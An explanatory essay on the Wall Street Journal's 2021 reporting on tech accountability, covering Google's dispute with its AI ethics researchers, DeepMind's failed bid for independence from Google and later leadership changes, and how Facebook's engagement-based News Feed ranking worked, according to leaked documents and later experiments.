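# The Wall Street Journal's reporting on AI and tech accountability in 2021

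## What the Journal covered in 2021 and the dispute over AI ethics at Google

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal, the US daily owned by News Corp, published several investigations into how large technology companies control their artificial intelligence and what they know about its effects. Two concerned DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. For another, the Journal tested the video app TikTok from outside. The longest, a series called the Facebook Files, drew on internal Facebook documents. The investigations appeared during and after a public dispute between Google and its own AI ethics researchers. Other outlets were first to report most of that dispute. The stories predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so the AI in them is mostly the software that picks posts and videos for people.

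Three founders started DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work a person can. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported $600 million. Alphabet, a holding company, has owned Google, and DeepMind through it, since 2015. In January 2021 the Journal reported that Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, had lost most of his management duties after staff accused him of bullying. On 21 May the Journal's Parmy Olson reported that Google had ended the founders' long effort to win a separate legal structure for DeepMind.

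The TikTok investigation followed in July. IRE (2021), an association of investigative journalists, credits fourteen Journal staff with it, including Rob Barry, Georgia Wells, John West and Joanna Stern. On 13 September, Jeff Horwitz opened the Facebook Files with an article on prominent users whom Facebook exempted from its rules. Four more articles came out in the next four days. Hendrix (2021), in *The Facebook Papers*, counted thirteen Journal pieces by 25 October. Horwitz has a byline on eleven of them, usually shared with colleagues such as Wells, Keach Hagey, Deepa Seetharaman, Justin Scheck, Newley Purnell and Sam Schechner. By then a consortium of 19 news organisations was also publishing from the same documents, which Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had leaked.

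The coverage of Facebook and TikTok refers repeatedly to ranking algorithms and engagement. A ranking algorithm is software that scores posts to determine which ones each user sees first. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) explained in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that Facebook's algorithm takes into account a user's friends, groups and liked pages, what advertisers have paid for, and what is popular at the moment. Engagement is what users do with a post, such as liking it, commenting on it or resharing it. Facebook's managers monitored engagement as a sign of the business's health, which is why it matters so much in the documents.

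### What the stories rested on

The DeepMind stories relied on people who would not let the Journal print their names. There may be no other way to report on a confidential personnel inquiry or a private negotiation. But readers cannot tell who the sources are, how much they saw, or whether they hold a grudge, so much depends on what the company will confirm. In Suleyman's case, Google and DeepMind confirmed a lot to CNBC, whose report The Standard ran as *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*. They said that staff had raised concerns, that an outside lawyer had looked into them, and that he was no longer managing large teams, but they would not say what the lawyer had concluded.

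Leaked documents are harder for a company to dismiss. They show what employees wrote and when, which is the best evidence of what Facebook knew. They are weaker evidence that the employees were right. One Facebook data scientist admitted in a 2020 memo that teams studying a fall in engagement "never really figured out why metrics declined". Some of the material is also second-hand. Two Facebook researchers relayed the information about Polish political parties from the parties themselves, which the documents do not name. Leaks are also selective, because the person who copies the files chooses what to take and reporters choose what to quote. In addition to the files, Hagey and Horwitz used outside traffic figures and interviewed the Facebook vice president in charge of News Feed ranking and more than a dozen publishing executives.

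The Journal's own summary of the series went further than its articles. In *The Facebook Files*, its entry for an Online News Association journalism prize, the Journal wrote that employees repeatedly confronted Facebook with evidence of harm and that the company did "barely anything" in response. Yet Hagey and Horwitz reported that in the spring of 2020 Facebook changed how it ranked civic and health information after tests showed that the change reduced false content. Mark Zuckerberg's reluctance to extend that change is a serious finding, but a narrower one than the prize entry suggests.

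The Journal had no comparable leak from TikTok and ran an experiment instead. Without telling TikTok, its staff set up more than 100 automated accounts and gave each a set of interests. The accounts could reveal those interests only by pausing on videos or rewatching them, according to 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok’s Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*. This kind of test needs no insider or company cooperation, and another newsroom could repeat it. It can show what the system serves to an account that behaves in a certain way, but not what TikTok's managers knew or wanted. The accounts also couldn't show how often real users end up seeing the same videos, because an automated account that consistently lingers on one kind of video is a poor stand-in for a person with mixed tastes and a short attention span.

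Hagey and Horwitz's article also discloses that News Corp, the Journal's owner, "has a commercial agreement to supply news through Facebook". S&P Global reported that under a 2019 deal, News Corp supplied headlines from the Journal and other Dow Jones titles for a licensing fee. News Corp also had a three-year deal with Google, which brought in payment for articles on a premium news product and a share in advertising. These deals gave News Corp a reason to go easy on both companies. It also had a reason to be harsh on Facebook, since the 2018 ranking change that the article criticises had cost many news publishers traffic. Neither interest shows that the reporting was wrong, but both make the documents more valuable, because anyone can weigh them without trusting the Journal.

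### The paper and Timnit Gebru's exit

Google's dispute with its AI ethicists began before any of these stories. The company had formed its Ethical AI team in 2017 around Margaret Mitchell, who had joined from Microsoft the year before. Timnit Gebru, well known for research showing that some facial recognition products performed poorly on darker skin, became co-lead in September 2018. Bloomberg reporters interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees and academic researchers for *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, published in April 2021. Insiders described at least two years of friction before the public break, over complaints of harassment and sexism and over research, including a plan to study whether the self-driving system of Waymo, a sister company, detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well.

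The final dispute was over large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of it. Google already used one, BERT, for many US searches. In a review in the spring of 2020, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, helped Gebru get a promotion. She recalled that he made one suggestion, that she help colleagues develop these models in a way consistent with Google's AI principles. She took the advice and wrote a survey of the risks, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", with Mitchell, University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and others. "Stochastic Parrots" warned that the models take in text from parts of the internet where prejudice is common, and may then repeat that prejudice. It also warned, in VentureBeat's summary, that people could mistake such models for genuine progress in language understanding.

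Shortly before Thanksgiving 2020, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru in a video meeting to retract the paper, which the group had already submitted to a conference, or remove the names of its five Google co-authors. Gebru refused by email and set conditions, writing that if Google could not meet them, she would find a suitable last day at the company. On 2 December, Kacholia replied that Google could not meet the conditions and that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

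Gebru says that Google fired her. She calls this "resignating", meaning that Google accepted a resignation she had never offered. In an email to staff quoted by VentureBeat, Dean said that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands, and that the company respected her decision. Gebru had also emailed a group of colleagues about Google's record on minority hiring, and she said publicly at the time that Google dismissed her because of that email, as Metz and Wakabayashi (2020) reported in The New York Times.

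Both sides agree on most of the sequence of events but disagree over whether a conditional offer to settle on a leaving date counts as giving notice. Gebru raised the possibility of leaving, so "fired over a paper" is a little too simple. But she had left the date open, and Google made her exit immediate, which is hard to reconcile with an ordinary resignation.

Dean told staff that the paper fell short of Google's standard for publication, Fortune (2020) reported. In his view it left out too many earlier studies, including some on how to make language models less biased. He also objected that the researchers had not given Google the usual time to review it. Several researchers told Bloomberg that the company did not enforce that rule evenly, and the co-authors said they had shown the paper to others at Google. Dean's scientific complaint may have had some merit, but surveys often miss citations,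 and authors can usually add them in revision. Missing citations don't explain the demand to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's researchers from it.

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed a petition against the dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, apologised for the doubts the episode had caused and promised a review.

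### A reorganisation and two more departures

On 18 February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering and one of its most senior Black executives, in charge of its scattered responsible-AI teams, which worked on the fairness, safety and social effects of its systems. Croak would report to Dean. According to a source quoted in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021), Kacholia would no longer oversee the ethics researchers. Croak said people in the field disagreed over whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and she hoped for a more diplomatic conversation. Several members of the Ethical AI team told VentureBeat that they had learned of their new boss from the press.

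Google dismissed Mitchell the next day. It said an investigation had found that she broke its code of conduct and security policies by removing "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", according to Kahn's *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021). Mitchell had been locked out of the company's systems for five weeks. She said the lockout came after she used automated software to search her emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she had been sending emails exchanged with Gebru to a personal Google Drive account and other addresses. If so, the two accounts describe much the same act and differ over whether she was breaching security or gathering evidence. Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit on the same day and did not release the findings, according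 to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021).

Samy Bengio, the research manager both women had reported to, resigned on 6 April. They had considered him an ally, and the February reorganisation had reduced his responsibilities. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) describes his farewell email, which did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute, so calling his resignation a protest would be a guess.

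The Journal did not lead the coverage of any of these events. Gebru announced her exit on Twitter, and The New York Times reported it the next day. The newsletter Platformer published her email to colleagues and Dean's reply. Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review explained the contents of the unpublished paper within two days. Axios obtained Pichai's memo and was the first to report the end of the inquiry. Bloomberg was the first to report Croak's appointment and also obtained Bengio's email. Reuters reported that Google had asked researchers to strike a positive tone on sensitive topics.

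### The promise to double the ethics staff

The Journal was involved in the story mainly as a host. At its Future of Everything Festival in May 2021, Croak said Google would enlarge her team to 200 researchers and that Pichai had committed to increasing the operating budget of a team that checks code and products for harm. "It severely damages the brand if things aren't done in an ethical way," she said. Trip Mickle reported the announcement in the Journal on 11 May. A licensed reprint is available from Kanebridge News as *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*.

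Mickle wrote of Google's "suppression of research" and cited a critical statement by the groups Black in AI and Queer in AI. But the only person he quoted by name was Croak, and he wrongly placed her appointment after Mitchell's dismissal, when it came the day before. Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* included interviews with the people affected. Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the ethics team, called extra headcount under the existing management "nothing but posturing". Google gave no timeline or budget.

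A year later, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* quoted Alex Hanna, a former senior research scientist on the team, as saying of the doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened." She and Baker had left in February 2022 for the research institute that Gebru founded. Hanna also called Google's process for approving papers arbitrary and said the outcome depended heavily on the reviewer. Blake Lemoine, an engineer still in the division, thought Google was "heading in the right direction", but said that product teams outside research did not have to seek an ethics review from his colleagues. Croak replied that the teams and the investment were still growing. Google declined to give figures.

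Hanna and Baker were critics of the company, and they left nine months into a pledge that Google had described as a plan for "the coming years". Their testimony still carries more weight than Croak's reply, because Google had the numbers and chose not to publish them. The target was also ambiguous, because a month before the pledge a Google spokesman had told Bloomberg that "hundreds of people" already worked on responsible AI. Whether 200 was a doubling or a cut depended on whom Google counted.

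The Journal returned to the subject on 27 May 2021 with an article on the growth of ethics teams at Google, Twitter, Salesforce and Accenture. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI ethics teams increasing in size to avoid compounding racism, discrimination* summarised the article. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's team, told the Journal that many companies had "burned through their trust capital", and EMARKETER's *As ethical AI teams proliferate, will Big Tech listen?* repeated the remark. There is little sign that the Journal investigated disputes inside those other teams in 2021 the way it investigated Facebook.

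Much of that growth did not last. Elon Musk dissolved Chowdhury's team after taking over Twitter, as Desmond recounted in *Update on AI Ethics*. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) described cuts at two more companies. Dean stayed at Google until August 2026, when Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he was leaving with several colleagues to start a company in which Google would invest.

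## DeepMind's failed bid for autonomy and Mustafa Suleyman's removal from management

Google's ethics researchers mostly told their story to other outlets, but on DeepMind's future the Journal had the news first. On 21 May 2021 Parmy Olson reported that Google had ended years of talks in which DeepMind's senior managers sought more independence. DeepMind told staff "late last month", meaning late April, according to The Verge's account, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive and a co-founder, gave them the news on a video call, as Singh (2021) wrote in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

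The managers had proposed several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. People familiar with the plans told Olson the reason was the founders' belief that AI as powerful as the kind they were researching "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google replied that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much it had spent on DeepMind. This was a fair point, since DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019. Its research had cut energy use in Google's data centres and improved battery life on Android phones, but The Verge thought the financial benefits were unclear.

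Google would have an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" review DeepMind's future work rather than give DeepMind a board of its own. Olson identified the ethics board on Twitter as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review body.

A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" over the years, and that it still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. The spokesperson thus confirmed the discussions but not who ended them or why, and did not address the founders' request for a legal position that Google could not take back. Operational autonomy means that a laboratory runs its own research, but its owner can withdraw that freedom.

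### The talks, step by step

The demand for outside control dates from DeepMind's sale. Olson later moved to Bloomberg and wrote *Supremacy* (2024), a book about the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI. In an interview with the podcast Keen On America, she said that Facebook had offered $800 million for DeepMind, but that Mark Zuckerberg rejected an ethics board whose independent members would legally control AGI once DeepMind built it. Google offered $650 million, slightly more than the figure usually reported, and agreed to the board, which Olson said "never actually happened".

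This power was narrow even on paper, because the board could not have stopped Google from using anything DeepMind made until someone had decided that a system counted as AGI.

Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, published in March 2026, gives the fullest account of what came next. It describes a 2015 safety board meeting that went badly. This seems to contradict Olson, but both accounts could be true if the board met without ever becoming an effective check on Google. That explanation is harder to reconcile with a 2019 report in The Economist, cited by The Verge, that the ethics board owned any AGI that DeepMind created. Perhaps the agreement gave the board that right, but nobody ever put it into practice.

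The founders then sought a nine-member board with a say over DeepMind itself. It would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, either side would have needed two of the independents to win a vote. With their support, DeepMind could have refused a military contract or an early product launch, for example, without waiting for anyone to declare that AGI had arrived. Its ability to do so would have depended heavily on who chose the independents.

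Sundar Pichai objected to DeepMind's bid for autonomy, arguing that AI was core to Google. Alphabet could give some independence to a business that search and advertising did not depend on, but Google expected to build DeepMind's research into almost everything it sold. A board that could refuse Google the use of that research would have had some control over Google's products.

Another proposal was to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities. Such a company has no shareholders. Its members promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails, and they normally take no profits. Google would have had no shares through which to appoint directors or sell the company. Unless a contract required it to license its systems to Google, DeepMind could have refused. Olson's phrase about a nonprofit's legal structure probably refers to this proposal, which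 would have given DeepMind much more independence than the nine-member board, under which Alphabet would have remained the owner.

DeepMind relied on Google for money, and would still have needed funding as a company without shareholders. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion, which would have covered about eighteen months of losses at the 2019 rate. The pledge could not secure DeepMind's independence either, because Google already owned the company and did not have to sell. It was more useful in negotiations, as evidence that the founders had another source of money.

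By 2018 the two sides had a term sheet, a preliminary summary of a deal's main points. The deal, which later collapsed, would have provided $15 billion over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year and more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss. Guaranteed funding would have made the other rights more useful, because a laboratory that can legally refuse its funder may still give in if the funder can cut its budget the following year.

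Mallaby's account supports the main points of Olson's report: the talks were real and lasted years, the founders wanted something close to a nonprofit, and Google would not give up control. It also describes a term sheet with a ten-year budget, which suggests that Google considered DeepMind's request very seriously and that cost alone does not explain the refusal. Readers of the 2021 coverage could easily have concluded that Google never seriously considered the request.

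The end of the talks is harder to date. According to a note on the Journal's podcast episode *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* (2021), Google ended them "last month", in April 2021. The Verge reported that DeepMind told its staff in late April. The 2018 deal may have failed before the 2021 announcement, and the founders may have had little left to negotiate by the time their employees heard about it.

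DeepMind had also lost its best ally. Google's co-founder Larry Page had a close bond with Hassabis and trusted him, so he gave DeepMind a lot of freedom, Olson told Keen On America. Page handed control of Google to Pichai in 2015, and control of Alphabet in December 2019. Freedom that depended on Page's trust would end when he left, so the founders had good reason to want it in writing. They now had to get it from Pichai, who had objected to it.

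### The complaints against Suleyman

Mustafa Suleyman led the talks for DeepMind. He also ran its ethics work and its applied division, which looked for practical uses for its research. Employees were complaining about how he used his power while he was asking Google to trust DeepMind's leaders with more of it.

DeepMind put Suleyman on leave in July 2019. The following month, *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) attributed the leave to controversy over some of the projects he had led. A DeepMind spokesperson said Suleyman was "taking some time out right now after 10 hectic years". In December he announced on Twitter that he would join Google in January, in a role that neither he nor Google had yet disclosed (Shead, 2019, *DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding*).

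The Journal connected the leave with bullying on 26 January 2021, about a year and a half after the events. "Artificial Intelligence Will Define Google's Future. For Now, It's a Management Challenge", published under Rob Copeland's byline, cited people familiar with the matter for its account of the complaints and the lost duties. Olson has since told Keen On America that she thinks she broke the story at the Journal. She may have contributed to Copeland's article or been thinking of a later one.

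Google and DeepMind confirmed the outside lawyer's inquiry in a joint statement the next day. They said that Suleyman had undertaken, and was continuing, "professional development training to address areas of concern". According to The Standard, they described his job at Google as an "individual contributor role" in AI policy and regulation. Suleyman told the Journal that he accepted feedback that he "drove people too hard" and that his management style was at times "not constructive". He apologised "unequivocally" to those affected. Neither the companies nor Suleyman used the word "bullying", but their replies leave little doubt that the Journal had the main facts right.

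Insider reported in August 2021 that complaints about Suleyman went back years and tended to concern bullying and public humiliation. At least two incidents reportedly led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each, according to Tech Brew's *After DeepMind's cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021). Insider also published an email in which DeepMind's leadership told staff that his management style "fell short" of the standards it expected.

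Mallaby describes the lawyer's 25-page report, whose conclusions the companies had withheld. Olson wrote in her Bloomberg column *Google AI Unit's High Ideals Are Tainted With Secrecy* that the law firm found Suleyman had bullied staff. DeepMind and Suleyman declined to comment on the matter for that column.

Pichai's objection explains the failure of the talks better than the complaints against Suleyman do, because it concerned Google's business and would have applied to any negotiator. The complaints can't have helped, since DeepMind lost its lead negotiator in the summer of 2019, when the 2018 deal was either unsigned or already dead.

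The affair exposes a gap in the plans for independence, which were designed to protect DeepMind's technology from Google but offered employees much less protection from DeepMind's own leaders. A source told CNBC that several of the complaints about Suleyman went to a member of an independent panel that DeepMind had set up to monitor its health care work. People would probably not have taken grievances about a manager to a health care panel if they had trusted the ordinary channels.

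Olson's column gives another reason to think those channels were poor. DeepMind had threatened a different employee with disciplinary action if she discussed her harassment complaint with her manager or colleagues. It later admitted that this was wrong, though it denied being deliberately secretive. Matt Whaley, a Unite union official who had advised DeepMind staff, said they were more afraid of speaking to management than workers at other technology firms were. The nine-member board might have helped, since its independent members could have questioned both the founders and Google. A company limited by guarantee would have had no parent company to step in, so its staff would have depended entirely on its board members.

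Google's intervention was hardly reassuring. It made Suleyman a vice-president two levels below Pichai, with no team to manage. Tech Brew contrasted this with Google's swift dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Suleyman also got a seat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, which was to review DeepMind's work after the autonomy talks failed. DeepMind had removed him from management, and the council was Google's internal substitute for the independent board he had negotiated for. His experience of AI policy may have justified the seat, but his appointment shows how little separated the council from the executives whose decisions it reviewed.

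### Whether a board would have made a difference

The founders have since concluded that governance structures do not deliver safety, and some evidence supports them. Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, but the board never did its job. Suleyman went on to co-found Inflection AI as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he still spoke well of such "governance structures" as experiments. Six months later Microsoft hired him and several of his colleagues to run its consumer AI division, which Inflection's legal form did not prevent.

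The verdict also suits people who asked for a check on their employer and did not get it. Google would not grant DeepMind the nine-member board, the company limited by guarantee or the guaranteed budget, so DeepMind's history is not evidence that any of them would have failed. The ethics board is a poor test too, because Google agreed to it but nobody could make Google run it.

Later events suggest the decisions a working board might have faced. Singh wrote that DeepMind had once drafted rules against the use of its AI in autonomous weapons or surveillance. In February 2025, Google removed from its public principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout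 led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned over the deal after months of internal lobbying. A group of London staff began a union drive.

Three Alphabet members on a board of nine could not have approved that contract alone. Under DeepMind's actual arrangement, employees could only petition or leave. That counts against the founders' verdict, though not decisively. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and still signed a similar agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Even if a board gives a laboratory the right to refuse such contracts, the board's members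 must be willing to accept consequences like these.

Hassabis still seems to favor outside checks. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that in July 2026 he called for a US-led watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. There is a sound argument for such a body, since a regulator, unlike a company board, could restrain every laboratory at once. But this does not make company boards useless. More likely, the founders stopped pursuing a check they could not win and then came to think less of it.

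### The change of leadership in August 2026

After the talks failed, DeepMind moved closer to Google's products. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. Google said the unit's research would "help power the next generation of our products and services". Hassabis had not won the right to refuse Google, but running the laboratory on which its AI products depended may, for a time, have given him more influence than a seat on a nine-member board.

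He gave up the post on 5 August 2026. He became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, its drug discovery company. Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. Jeff Dean's departure became public the same day, but a Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

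Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, is an independent public benefit corporation, with Google as an investor and cloud provider. Dean told The New York Times that the company might make decisions outside its "purist financial interests", Axios reported. This is close to the relationship with Google that DeepMind's founders once wanted. Google presumably found it easier to accept from a start-up than from a laboratory it already owned and relied on.

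Accounts of why Hassabis stepped back differ. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out, that he had been handing work to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year, and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. According to The Week's *Google*, Olson wrote in her Bloomberg column that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out among senior executives. This suspicion is weaker evidence than the account from people who know his thinking, though they may want his exit to look graceful.

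Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan, on condition of anonymity, that the change shifted power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They said that DeepMind losing a chief executive without a replacement meant Google was partly absorbing it. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, which fits what Albergotti heard.

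Google disputed that power was moving to Mountain View. Its spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy" under Kavukcuoglu. Both sides may be describing the same arrangement, in which Kavukcuoglu can choose research projects freely while Pichai has firmer control over the unit's purpose. The engineers are better placed to notice a gradual loss of separation, but three people cannot speak for the whole laboratory, and they were talking during a bad year of missed deadlines and departing colleagues. Legally, DeepMind had little independence left to lose, because Google had kept the control that the founders tried to limit. The engineers feared losing informal independence, which a DeepMind spokesperson had described in 2021 as operational autonomy and a Google spokesperson now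 called research autonomy.

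## How Facebook's ranking and automated enforcement worked, according to its own documents

Facebook's software determined what nearly three billion people saw on the platform. The documents Frances Haugen leaked describe two parts of it: the algorithm that ranked posts in the News Feed and the systems that looked for posts that broke the rules.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research that passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz, whose full article is in the US House record, found a second motive in memos and training videos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, users had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that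 people might eventually leave. One employee explained in a training video how the two motives were compatible: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

### How the points worked

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction (one of the emotion emojis), a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5. A significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

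A post with 200 likes and 5 reactions scores 200 + 25 = 225 before multipliers. A post with 40 likes, 20 reactions and 15 significant comments scores 40 + 100 + 450 = 590, more than two and a half times as much, even though it drew 75 interactions and the first post drew 205. About three quarters of the second post's score comes from its 15 comments, and the published points for those comments are the same whether the commenters were congratulating or insulting each other.

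The algorithm ranked posts using predictions of how people would respond. One of these, "downstream MSI", estimated the comments and shares a post would get further along a chain of reshares. If Anna reshared a post, for example, her friends might reshare it again, and strangers might end up arguing about it. The post was more likely to appear in Anna's feed if the algorithm predicted those later comments and shares, even if she would never see them.

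### Evidence of harm and the proposed fixes

The change did part of what Facebook wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

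Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, the comments alone were worth 480,000 points before multipliers. Peretti had a reason to want the change reversed, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's own data scientists took his complaint seriously and wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

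In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". That was the team's own estimate, and the party had an interest in blaming Facebook for its tone. But the researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India, which makes the Polish account more credible. The article also cites Constella Intelligence, a risk protection firm, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. This is weaker evidence, because the constitutional crisis could have produced much of that increase under any algorithm.

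Facebook's staff proposed several remedies. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on downstream MSI, which Facebook weakened for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change beyond those subjects and a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. She later told colleagues that he was open to testing it but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

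This condition was hard to meet. The proposal was meant to stop Facebook from promoting posts for their likelihood of setting off long chains of comments and shares. MSI counted comments and shares, so it would probably fall if the proposal worked. The word "material" allowed for a small drop, but the integrity team, whose job was to reduce harmful content, still had to show that a safer feed would barely lower MSI.

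Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the company had concluded that the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

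### What later experiments found

Stone was answering a broader claim than the article made. Hagey and Horwitz reported that Facebook's ranking rewarded angry posts and that publishers and parties responded by writing more of them. Most of the later experiments address a separate question, whether readers then became more hostile to their opponents.

Academics and researchers at Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in October 2021, ran experiments during the 2020 US election. In one, a study of 23,000 people, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed reshares from the feeds of a random set of users for three months (*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, 2023). Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly, but they knew less about the news.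 Andrew Guess, who led the study, explained in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Facebook's data scientists were therefore right that reshares spread bad material, but removing all reshares, a much blunter step than limiting deep ones, also removed useful news.

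Guess also led an experiment with 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December 2020. Those whose feeds showed the newest posts first spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil and hateful content, which fits the Journal's account of ranking making the feed angrier, but on both platforms they saw more political and untrustworthy content. Again, the researchers found no significant change in polarisation or other key attitudes. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

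The choice of period may have hidden some effects. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the chronological-feed study did not account for emergency changes that Facebook made to its algorithm after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. Facebook had also weakened downstream MSI for civic posts that spring. Users who kept the normal feed therefore no longer saw political posts ranked as they had been under the 2018 algorithm. Neither study could test how ranking affects what people and parties choose to post, since a Polish party, for example, has no reason to soften its posts when some Americans get a different feed for three months.

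A newer paper from the Meta collaboration, published in Science Advances in July 2026, reached a similar result for untrustworthy sources. Most users rarely saw them, and removing them did not measurably change users' beliefs. A misinformation researcher warned in University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that platforms might use the study to exonerate themselves.

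An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests one reason for caution about these null results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the activist accounts it had led them to. Meta's chronological-feed experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it could have missed a lasting effect of earlier exposure. However, neither switch on X significantly changed affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party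 than towards the other.

Researchers have changed that feeling more successfully by targeting particular kinds of posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in Science, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. After three days without changes, a browser extension reordered the treatment groups' feeds. A language model identified posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, which made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Given the margins of error, either effect could be close to zero, but similar shifts in opposite directions make chance a less likely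 explanation.

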